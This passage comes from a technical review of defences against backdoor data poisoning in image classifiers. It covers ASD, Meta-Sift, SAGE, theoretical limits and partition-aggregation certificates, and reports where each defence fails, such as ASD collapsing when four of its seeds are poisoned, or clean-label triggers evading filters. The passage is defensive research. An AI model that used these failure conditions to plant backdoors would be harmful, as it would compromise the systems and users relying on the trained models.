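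The defence broke down when Gao and colleagues skipped the early stage, the first 60 epochs. An untrained network then selected the first 25,000 images, essentially at random. In that test they poisoned 20% of the data for the dirty-label attacks, so a random half would contain about 5,000 poisoned images with false labels.

Gao and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against ASD. The first uses the small-gradient trigger that defeated DBD at a strength of 32 levels. This trigger is meant to keep the loss of poisoned images from falling faster than that of clean ones. At the same strength, it succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. The second moves the features of triggered images toward those of the target class, and succeeded 1.5% of the time against ASD. In both cases the attacker fitted the trigger to a single network trained in advance. ASD changes its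 network's training data at every epoch, and Gao and colleagues think the trigger transfers poorly to that network. An attacker who simulated ASD's training while searching for a trigger would be a harder test.

ASD did worse in an independent comparison. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested ASD against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time on average. ASD still worked against BadNets (2.1%), the blended attack (5.3%) and WaNet (8.8%), but the input-aware attack succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the original tests. BPP, another attack whose trigger varies between images, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

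Clean-label attacks exposed a more basic weakness in ASD. SIG's stripes succeeded 99.5% of the time and CTRL's frequency pattern 89.3%. A cat image with added stripes still looks like the verified cats, so it can have a low loss in the first epochs and enter the clean pool with its correct label. The later stages provide no evidence against the link between the stripes and "cat". These attacks poisoned half of the target class, twice the share in Gao and colleagues' label-consistent test, which probably made them stronger. ASD also failed against two attacks that change only labels, which succeeded 62.2% and 100% of the time.

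Researchers disagree on whether 100 seeds count as trusted data. The CLIP-guided comparison lists ASD among the defences that need only the poisoned dataset. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* classes ASD as needing prior clean data and therefore leaves it out of its comparison. That paper and *Mellivora Capensis* both propose ways to split the data without seeds.

### Poisoned seeds

ASD tolerates a few poisoned seeds. Gao and colleagues replaced one to four of the 100 seeds with poisoned images and repeated the CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives the attack success rates.

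| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

With one more poisoned seed, two of the attacks went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. Clean accuracy stayed above 93% with four poisoned seeds, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the failure.

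The four poisoned images among the 100 seeds all carry the target label, so they presumably made up four of the ten "cat" seeds. A defender who skipped the checking could easily draw that many. In the worked case, where a third of the images labelled "cat" are poisoned, ten drawn at random would include at least four poisoned ones 44% of the time. For a label-consistent attack that poisons a quarter of the target class, the chance is 22%.

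Using fewer seeds is also risky. With one seed per class, the blended attack succeeded 99.1% of the time and WaNet 99.7%. With five per class, no attack succeeded more than 10.4% of the time, but accuracy under the blended attack dropped to 86.8%. Which seeds were used mattered less than how many. Over five random draws of ten clean images per class, the average attack success rates were between 1.5% and 2.2%.

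### Seeds from ImageNet

For a defender with no verified CIFAR-10 images at all, Gao and colleagues offer a variant that borrows its seeds from another dataset.

1. Put 100 clean ImageNet images in the clean pool, treat all of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set as unlabelled, and train for 10 epochs.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and train the classifier head for one epoch on CIFAR-10 with all its given labels.
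3. Use the resulting network as the starting point for ASD.

After the second step, the network classified about 52% of clean images correctly, with attack success rates between 8.9% and 10.2%. Even this weak network ranked the images well enough to replace the seeds. The full defence then reached 92.1% to 92.9% accuracy and kept the success rates of the four attacks between 2.4% and 3.5%.

The defender still needs 100 clean images, but can take them from a well-known public collection without inspecting any of the suspect data. The second step deserves more testing because Gao and colleagues blame a longer version of it for DBD's failure against the input-aware attack. They tested the variant only on BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, all of which DBD had also stopped on CIFAR-10.

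### How pure a base set must be

Most defences that rely on verified data need more of it than ASD does and tolerate fewer mistakes in it. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added some poisoned or mislabelled examples to the base sets of five such defences and measured how much worse each defence performed.

| Defence and its purpose | Size of base set | Result with a clean base set | Bad examples added | Result afterwards |
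|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 1 | 3.11% of poison found |
| MNTD, finds backdoored networks | 1,000 | Detection score 99.92% | 10 | Detection score 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, repairs a network | 1,000 | Attack success 18.83% | 30 | Attack success 62.67% |
| I-BAU, repairs a network | 1,000 | Attack success 12.58% | 8 | Attack success 81.82% |
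| MW-Net, trains despite false labels | 100 | Accuracy 91.18% | 20 | Accuracy 81.84% |

Random guessing would find 50% of the poison and match MNTD's detection score of 50%, so a single bad image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing. The two repair methods reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to some of the base images, and train the network to ignore it. Training on a poisoned base image instead makes the network respond to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues say I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds the trigger to fewer base images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them.

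ASD probably tolerates one to three bad seeds better because it guarantees the seeds a place in the clean pool for only 60 epochs, and thousands of other images soon outnumber them.

### What human inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could produce a pure base set by checking the images. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. They gave each set to three inspectors, who saw every image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

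The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned examples when the attacker changed only the label, and 10.8% when the attacker changed both the label and the image. When the attacker changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, compared with 90% for someone who flagged a random tenth of the images. The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of image resolution to future work.

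To combine these error rates with ASD's limit of three poisoned seeds, suppose the defender draws images labelled "cat" at random, has an inspector check each one, and keeps the first ten that pass.

| Poison among images labelled "cat" | Chance of at least four poisoned seeds, unchecked | The same, after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One third, with false labels | 44% | About 0.2% |
| One quarter, with correct labels | 22% | 20% |

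Inspection removes almost all the risk from false labels but barely changes the risk from clean-label poison. A defender worried about clean-label attacks needs images from a trusted source or a better way to select them.

Existing detectors did not provide a clean subset. Zeng and colleagues used spectral signatures and the early-loss test from anti-backdoor learning to select the 100 least suspicious images in each class. Both methods did worse than random selection against some attacks.

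### Meta-Sift's two-level optimisation

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift to select a clean base set automatically. It relies on the idea that a network trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. The defender looks for a way to divide the dataset $D$ into a training part $B$ and a test part so that a network trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on the rest:

$$\max_B \sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L(\theta^*(B),z),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z).$$

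This is a two-level problem because the outer search for $B$ contains an inner one, the training of a network on each candidate $B$.

Suppose the data consists of eight clean images and two frog images stamped with a trigger and labelled "cat". A network trained on the eight clean images hasn't learned the trigger, so each frog might have a loss of 5, for a total of 10. If one frog is swapped with a clean image from the training part, the network learns the trigger. The other frog's loss might then fall to 0.1 and the held-out clean image's loss might be 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The correct division therefore scores much higher.

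Training on the two frogs and testing on the eight clean images could score even higher, perhaps 3 per image or 24 in total. To rule this out, Zeng and colleagues require $B$ to contain at least half of the data. The method therefore assumes that clean images are the majority, both overall and within each class. In their main tests, the attacker poisoned at most a third of the target class. As with activation clustering, a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 reaches the limit of the clean-majority assumption in the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%.

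Nobody could train a network for every possible division of 50,000 images. Meta-Sift therefore gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small additional network $S$ with parameters $\psi$ computes from the image's loss $L_i$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\psi\sum_i\big(1-S(L_i(\theta^*);\psi)\big)L_i(\theta^*),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i S(L_i(\theta);\psi)\,L_i(\theta).$$

An image with weight 0.9 counts mostly as training data, and one with weight 0.1 mostly as test data. The defender first trains the classifier on all the data for one epoch, then makes one more pass through it, following these steps for each batch.

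1. Make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
2. Calculate how a change in $S$ would have altered the classifier and hence the outer objective, and adjust $S$ accordingly. To save time, this calculation uses only some of the classifier's last layers.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial, and update it with the new weights.

The defender repeats the training with different random seeds, then uses each trained pair of networks to assign a weight to a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The images with the highest average weights in each class form the base set. On CIFAR-10, this takes five runs of about 100 seconds each.

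### Meta-Sift's results and limits

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and under nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. None of the selected sets contained a poisoned image in any of three runs.

If an attack has a single target class, only images with that label can be poisoned, and on CIFAR-10 they make up 100 of the 1,000. The figure from three runs without an error therefore rests on at most 300 such images. Even if all the choices were independent, 300 without an error would not rule out a true error rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a base set with ten images of the target class would contain a poisoned one about 10% of the time, and one poisoned image is enough to disable the frequency detector.

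The selected sets worked in practice. When I-BAU defended against BadNets on traffic signs, the attack succeeded 10.65% of the time with a base set from Meta-Sift, 12.58% with a verified one, and 96.55% with one drawn at random from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues suspect the sifted images did slightly better than verified ones because the sifted images are unusually typical of their classes.

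Meta-Sift becomes less precise as it selects more images. On the traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed only labels, but when the attacker had changed only images, its precision began to fall at about 2,000, or 5% of the data. Two thousand images are too few to train a good classifier but would be more than enough for ASD, which needs ten per class. Zeng and colleagues tested the sifted sets with other defences, however.

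Meta-Sift also assumes that every attack makes the poisoned data different enough from the clean data to raise the loss. A frog labelled "cat" is clearly different enough, but a cat with a faint pattern and the correct label may not be, since a network trained on clean cats could still recognise it. This may be why precision falls sooner for such attacks. Zeng and colleagues tried to break the assumption by adding noise to poisoned images, first so that a clean network would assign them a low loss, and then to raise the weights they received from Meta-Sift's own trained networks. The top 1,000 images were still clean in both tests, but the tests don't rule out a better attack.

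### Learning from verified poison

Inspection sometimes confirms that an image is poisoned, but the defences above do not use that information. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) start from 20 verified clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two verified poisoned ones. These are too few to train a detector, so the researchers compare every other image with these 22 and delete those that resemble the poisoned pair more than the clean images.

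The comparison uses features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset that the defender has to trust. If $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one, the estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j))\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j))},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the sums run over the 22 verified images. The defender deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. Because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, a candidate must be noticeably closer to the poisoned pair. If its similarity is $s_p$ to both poisoned images and $s_c$ to all the clean ones, deletion requires

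$$s_p-s_c\ge\frac{\ln 10}{\tau}.$$

Han and colleagues report two learned values of $\tau$, about 13.0 and 3.5, for what appears to be the same set-up. The required difference is 0.18 with the larger value and 0.65 with the smaller, so the smaller value makes the test much stricter.

SAGE did best against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and held the attack success rate to 5% or less. It deleted 769 to 995 images, at most 2% of the training set, but between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean.

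The results against backdoors were weaker. In the table, the attacker poisoned 500 images of one class, 1% of the training set, without changing any labels. Narcissus computes a trigger that strongly suggests the target class. The "Wicked" attacks use older triggers but choose which images to poison.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% |
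| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% |

Clean accuracy with SAGE stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. FLARE, a detector that needs no verified examples, reduced the success rates of the three Wicked attacks to about 10% or below, but the resulting classifiers were right only about half the time.

Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift as a filter, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. Against the attacks without a trigger, this removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The result shows that Meta-Sift's ranking is a poor guide to which images are poisoned, but it does not contradict the reported 100% precision, which concerns the highest-ranked images.

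The balance of the clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew the examples at random, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they took equal numbers from each class. A random draw can miss a class, and SAGE then has no verified example to compare with that class's images.

Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a defender would have to examine about 200 random images to find two, and the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most images of this kind. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert who makes no mistakes, and they did not test a verified set with errors. Suppose the expert passed two poisoned images as clean, and a third poisoned image resembled those two and the two correctly identified ones equally. Under the formula, the third image's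 estimated probability of being poisoned would fall just below 0.5, and SAGE would keep it.

They tested no adaptive attacks either. They thought the most promising one would make the poisoned images differ from one another, so that a verified pair reveals little about the rest. The attacker would not need to know the feature extractor or the verified images, though each poisoned image might contribute less to the attack.

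## What can be proved without trusted data, 2020 to 2023

Most of the evidence for the defences described so far comes from experiments, and many of these defences failed when other groups tried new attacks. Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers instead tried to prove what a defender can and cannot achieve without any data verified as clean.

### One dataset, two histories

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 cat images in CIFAR-10 come from an animal shelter that prints a small logo in the corner of its photographs, and no other image has the logo. A network trained on this data can learn the logo as a trigger for "cat". Now suppose there is no shelter, and an attacker added the same logo to the same 250 images. The two training sets are identical, so a detector must give the same result for both, which means it either wrongly flags the shelter's images as poisoned or fails to flag the attacker's.

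*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* supports this argument with natural-looking features. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as "cat". Some triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 network more likely to classify an image as "deer".

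The argument is most convincing for clean-label attacks. If the logo appeared on frogs labelled "cat", a defender would have reason to be suspicious, but only by assuming that similar images should have the same label. A careless labeller could also have produced the same data. The argument also applies only to detection, because a defender who wants the network to ignore the logo doesn't need to know who put it there.

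### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied when a model can learn a backdoor. Their theory assumes two classes and a family of models that includes one that classifies all clean data correctly. The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and gives them the other label. The learner then picks any model in the family that fits the whole training set without error.

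Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is between 1 and 3 for cats and between −3 and −1 for frogs. The second, $x_2$, is the brightness of a corner pixel and is always 0 in clean images. A model that answers "cat" when $x_1 > 0$ is always right on clean data, and so is one that answers "cat" when

$$x_1+4x_2>0.$$

If the attacker sets the corner pixel of a frog image to 1, the second model's score is between 1 and 3, so it outputs "cat". No test on clean images can distinguish the two models.

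Manoj and Blum define a classifier family's memorization capacity as the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from clean data, that the family can label in any combination while still classifying clean data correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the groups of images that the allowed triggers can produce. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

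For a linear model with $d$ input numbers and clean data that varies in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack does not grow with the number of clean ones, so collecting more clean data doesn't stop the attack from working. This is consistent with the earlier finding that about 50 poisoned images among 600,000 can be enough.

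For some simple problems, a model has no capacity to memorize false labels while still classifying all clean data correctly. If clean data fills a convex region without gaps, any linear rule through the origin that differs from the true one misclassifies some clean data. More flexible models can have spare capacity even then. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the true rule changes class once, and the model may change class five times. The model can memorize false labels for at least two isolated points, because each needs at most two of the four extra changes.

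A defender can sometimes remove the spare capacity by restricting the model. In the linear model of Wang and colleagues, the trigger $\Delta$ had to contribute at least $2m$ to the score. With $m=1$, this means the weights must have length

$$\lVert w\rVert\ge\frac{2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

If a boundary can separate the clean classes while staying at least a distance $\gamma$ from every clean example, weights of length $1/\gamma$ are enough to fit the clean data. For $\gamma = 0.5$ that length is 2, but learning a trigger no longer than 0.5 requires weights of length at least 4. If the data contains enough poison, a defender who limits the length to 2 cannot fit it perfectly, and the remaining errors show that something is wrong. However, the right limit depends on $\gamma$, a property of the clean data that the defender would have to know in advance.

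Manoj and Blum also compare filtering with robust learning, here meaning learning a classifier that stays correct when someone adds any allowed trigger. They prove that a good enough filter makes robust learning possible when up to a third of the data is poisoned. Conversely, a robust learning method can be turned into a filter for data with up to a sixth poisoned, provided the method tolerates twice that share of poisoned data. The filter only has to find enough poisoned examples for robust training on the rest to succeed.

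This suggests that relabelling images or ignoring labels, as in the earlier sections, does not avoid the problem of telling poison from clean data. If such a method were reliably robust, a defender could also use it to filter out the poison. But the proof applies only when the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can train against the worst of them, which is more than the usual threat model allows. It also covers only poison with false labels, and Manoj and Blum note that their theory doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

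### Assuming the trigger is the strongest feature

Because some assumption is unavoidable, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes one linked to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a logo. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which a network favours the given label on images with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

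$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

Suppose the margin for stamped images labelled "cat" is −4 when the network is trained on no other stamped images, 5 when it is trained on 300, and 5.1 when it is trained on 1,000. The average strength is 0.03 over the first 300 images and about 0.0001 over the next 700.

An effective attack must raise the margin from low to high, so the curve has to be steep somewhere. The assumption also requires the trigger to be stronger, at one particular point on the curve, than any other feature shared by equally many images. The paper argues that a stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to remove the attacker's instead. A defender might still want to remove the attacker's trigger, because the attacker knows about it and intends to use it. The assumption also doesn't distinguish attackers from shelters, so the method would remove the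 shelter's cat images if its logo were the strongest feature.

The detection method has four steps.

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10.
2. For every image $z$, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from the list of images used in training. The weight $w_{zi}$ estimates how much including image $i$ raises the margin of image $z$.
3. Search for groups of images that raise one another's margins the most.
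4. Delete the images that appear most often in these groups and train a new network.

For a group $V$ of $p$ images out of $n$, the estimated strength is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in V}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in V}w_{zi}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin V}w_{zi}\right).$$

If images in the group raise one another's margins by 0.03 on average and other images lower them by 0.001, the strength is 0.031. The paper proves that the group with the highest strength is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features and the linear formulas are accurate enough. But finding that group is computationally intractable in general, and the defender would need to know $p$. The researchers therefore used a local search, which the proof doesn't cover, and ran it from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes.

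They tested eight attacks and usually deleted a tenth of the data. The defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The assumption failed in one of the eight cases, a dirty-label attack with 5% of the data poisoned. A random half of that training set contains about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that one more made no difference. Even when the researchers supplied the true poisoned group, the estimated strength ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the other cases. Training on a random 30% of the data instead raised this to 99.3%. The researchers found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned, whereas a real defender would have to guess that the attacker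 had used too much poison for the test to work.

*BAN* (2024) also found that backdoor features from BadNets and the blended attack stand out less inside the network than those from WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP. This suggests that how strongly a trigger stands out depends on the attack and the test. The finding doesn't refute the assumption, because it doesn't measure the effect of adding a training image.

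### Groups that do not help one another

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, start from a different assumption, that training on poison doesn't help a network classify clean data, and vice versa. (Meta-Sift later relied on a related idea, that training on clean data leaves a high loss on poison.) Their theory covers two classes. Let $\epsilon(S)$ be the average error on a set $S$ after training on a random part of it, such as a quarter. Let $\epsilon(S\mid T)$ be the error on $S$ when the random part comes from $S$ and $T$ together. The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if

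$$\epsilon(S)\le\epsilon(S\mid T).$$

A mixture might contain 80 clean images and 20 poisoned ones. If a network trained on part of the mixture misclassifies 5% of the clean images and 20% of the poisoned ones, judged by their given labels, its overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If training on each group alone gives an error of 4% for the clean group and 10% for the poisoned group, the clean group has a lower error than the mixture.

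The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a set $S$ consists of a clean part $U$ and a poisoned part $V$, then

$$|S|\,\epsilon(S)=|U|\,\epsilon(U\mid V)+|V|\,\epsilon(V\mid U)\ge|U|\,\epsilon(U)+|V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

At least one part alone must therefore have an error no higher than the mixture's, so the smallest subset with the lowest possible error is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. The defender can remove that subset and repeat the search on the remaining data until none is left.

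This guarantee is weak by itself because the smallest best subset may be a single image, which is pure but useless. A network trained on one image will normally classify that image correctly. If the incompatibility is strict in at least one direction, every best subset is pure, so the defender can take the largest. The theorem also requires every subset of the clean data to be incompatible with every subset of the poison, which nobody could check on a real dataset.

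Once the data is in pure groups, the defender still has to find out which are clean. Jin and colleagues train a network on each group, and each network votes for every group in which it classifies more than half of the images according to their labels. Votes are weighted by the size of the group the network was trained on. Suppose there are clean groups of 400 and 300 images and a poisoned group of 300. The networks trained on clean groups vote for both clean groups but not for the poisoned one, so each clean group gets at least 700 of the 1,000 votes and the poisoned group gets at most 300.

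The vote is correct under these conditions:

- Every group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned.
- A network trained on any clean group is right on more than half of any other clean group, and on no more than half of any poisoned group.
- More than half of all the data is clean.

The last condition requires a trusted majority instead of verified examples. Unlike activation clustering and Meta-Sift, it doesn't require most images in the target class to be clean.

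Computing $\epsilon$ for every subset is impossible, so the practical version approximates the search. It repeatedly trains on a random quarter of the current subset, keeps the images with the lowest loss, and shrinks the subset. On CIFAR-10 this produces eight subsets, each with about 12% of the data. Three runs give 24 networks, which vote on individual images. Jin and colleagues prove that a simplified version converges to a local optimum, but nothing guarantees that the resulting subsets are pure.

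In tests, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. This rate was measured only on images that the network classified correctly without the trigger. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, compared with 93% for training on unpoisoned data. The defence succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of the source class, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. In one case, with birds labelled as dogs, it missed 47 of 500 poisoned images at 10% and 981 of 1,000 at 20%. It also stopped 20 of 24 attacks by an adversary who chose which images to poison after watching the method run on clean data.

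The assumption is less plausible for clean-label poison, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out, because a network can still learn about cats from a stamped image of a cat. Jin and colleagues saw this in their own experiments, where adding clean-label poison raised accuracy on clean images of the attacked class, although overall clean accuracy fell. They used images made harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues had proposed. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* tested the defence on stamped images without those changes. At 10% poisoning, accuracy was only 71.3% on images with the trigger, compared with 86.0% on clean images. Images of cats with the shelter's logo would be similarly compatible with images of other cats.

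### A vote that limits the damage

A defender can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. Levine and Feizi (2020) do this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* with an ensemble of classifiers that vote. Their semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, protects against an attacker who changes labels but not images.

1. Train one feature extractor on all the images without labels, using SimCLR for CIFAR-10.
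2. Sort the images by their pixel values and deal them in turn into $k$ groups, so that labels have no influence on the grouping.
3. For each group, train a linear classifier on the shared features using only that group's labels.
4. Let the $k$ classifiers vote on each test image. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Each label belongs to one group, so changing it can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$, the result cannot change unless the attacker changes more than

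$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

labels. The brackets mean rounding down, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers give a test image 820 votes for "frog", 100 for "cat", and fewer for every other class. Ties go to the class with the lower number, which in CIFAR-10 is "cat", so $\rho$ is (820 − 101)/2 = 359.5, rounded down to 359. After 359 changed labels, "frog" still leads by at least 461 to 459. One more changed label could produce a tie at 460, which "cat" would win.

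The certificate holds whichever labels the attacker chooses, and it needs no verified examples. It is conservative because it assumes that a single false label can always change a classifier, although a classifier trained on 50 labels will often be unaffected. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) identifies this worst-case assumption and looks for exact limits instead.

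The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the number of label changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Classifiers | Labels per classifier | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

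The number of certified label changes can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so certifying more changes requires more classifiers, each trained on fewer labels. Because the features are good, using twenty times as many classifiers reduced the accuracy of the vote by less than two points. The method certified 392 label changes, compared with 175 for the previous best method, but 392 is only 0.8% of the training labels.

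Levine and Feizi studied a simpler task, distinguishing the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They split the images into two clusters and used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. To change the predictions, an attacker would need enough false labels to outvote the correct ones. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and all its correct answers were certified to hold even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were false.

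The certificate is void if the attacker alters even one image. All the classifiers share an extractor trained on every image, so one altered image could change the features they all use, and therefore any number of votes. It could also change the sorted order and move other images into different groups. Assigning each image to a group by its own content would prevent this regrouping, but the altered image could still affect the extractor. In the worked case, the certificate would not apply even if the attacker had stamped the square on only one frog. The attacks on self-supervised learning show that altered images can do real harm to an extractor.

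Levine and Feizi's basic version, DPA, removes this weakness by training a separate network, including its extractor, on each group. Its certificate counts images added or removed, so an altered image counts as two changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such guarantees also cover test images with a trigger, provided the trigger would not fool an ensemble trained without poisoned data.

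Certification reduces accuracy much more when the networks don't share features. With 50 networks, DPA was 70.16% accurate on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images were certified against nine insertions or deletions, or four altered images. With 1,000 networks, accuracy fell to 44.52%, so fewer than half of the test images could be certified at all. Jin and colleagues report that the best later method of this kind could certify 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images.

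## Separating the data without verified examples, 2024 to 2026

Guarantees against altered images still reduce accuracy so much that most recent work has returned to finding the poisoned images. ASD needs only ten verified images per class, which Gao and colleagues consider easier to obtain than the larger clean sets of earlier defences. Several newer defences need no verified images. Most of these deliberately train a network to learn the backdoor, then use it to identify the poisoned images.

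Like anti-backdoor learning, the newer methods assume that a network learns a trigger earlier and more easily than it learns to recognize an object such as a frog. Anti-backdoor learning isolated a fixed 1% of the images, whereas the newer methods try to isolate all the poisoned images, however many there are, and train a second network on the rest.

### A network to sacrifice

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* trains two networks side by side. The Victim learns the backdoor, and the Beneficiary is the network that the defender keeps. To sort the images, the defender uses the entropy of the Victim's predictions,

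$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. After one epoch, the Victim might give a stamped frog the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for cat, frog and ship, for an entropy of 0.11. A clean frog with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03. The given label plays no part in the score.

1. Train the Victim on everything for one epoch. From then on, train it only on the images whose entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs.
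2. Train the Beneficiary for 100 epochs on the images above the threshold, and update the Victim every five epochs.
3. For another 100 epochs, also train the Beneficiary on the suspicious images, using its own pseudo-labels after subtracting the Victim's predictions from them.

Subtracting the Victim's probabilities limits how much the Beneficiary reinforces its own errors. If the Beneficiary still has a backdoor and gives the stamped frog the pseudo-label "cat", but the Victim's probability for "cat" is 0.98, only 0.02 of that label remains. The correct pseudo-label "frog" would keep 0.99. Subtraction should also help with clean-label poison, which ordinary pseudo-labelling leaves intact. A stamped cat gets the correct pseudo-label "cat", but the Victim also assigns that class a high probability, so the Beneficiary learns almost nothing from the image. Cat images without the trigger can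 lose part of their labels in the same way.

A technique called AttentionMix weakens the poison that the filter misses. It finds the region of an image that most activates the network and blends it with the same region of another image. In a stamped image, that region is likely to contain the trigger. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after the researchers added each part.

| Parts used | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
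|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.76% | 95.84% | 95.18% | 96.93% |
| Filtering | 10.01% | 76.70% | 90.97% | 93.04% | 2.70% |
| AttentionMix added | 0.42% | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% | 2.09% |
| Pseudo-labels added | 1.21% | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% | 3.29% |
| Subtraction added, suspicious images only | 1.00% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% | 1.06% |
| Subtraction added, all images | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.54% | 1.13% | 1.01% |

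Filtering alone hardly affected WaNet or the input-aware attack, so the Victim had not learned those triggers well enough to expose most of the poisoned data. The later parts make up for this, although pseudo-labels slightly strengthened three of the attacks until the researchers added the subtraction.

The full defence kept clean accuracy between 93.91% and 94.37%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, no attack succeeded more than 1.92% of the time. The researchers derived the threshold of 0.2 by fitting two bell curves to the entropies from runs with BadNets and the blended attack. A version that refits the curves for each dataset kept the success rate of every attack on CIFAR-10 at or below 2.51%.

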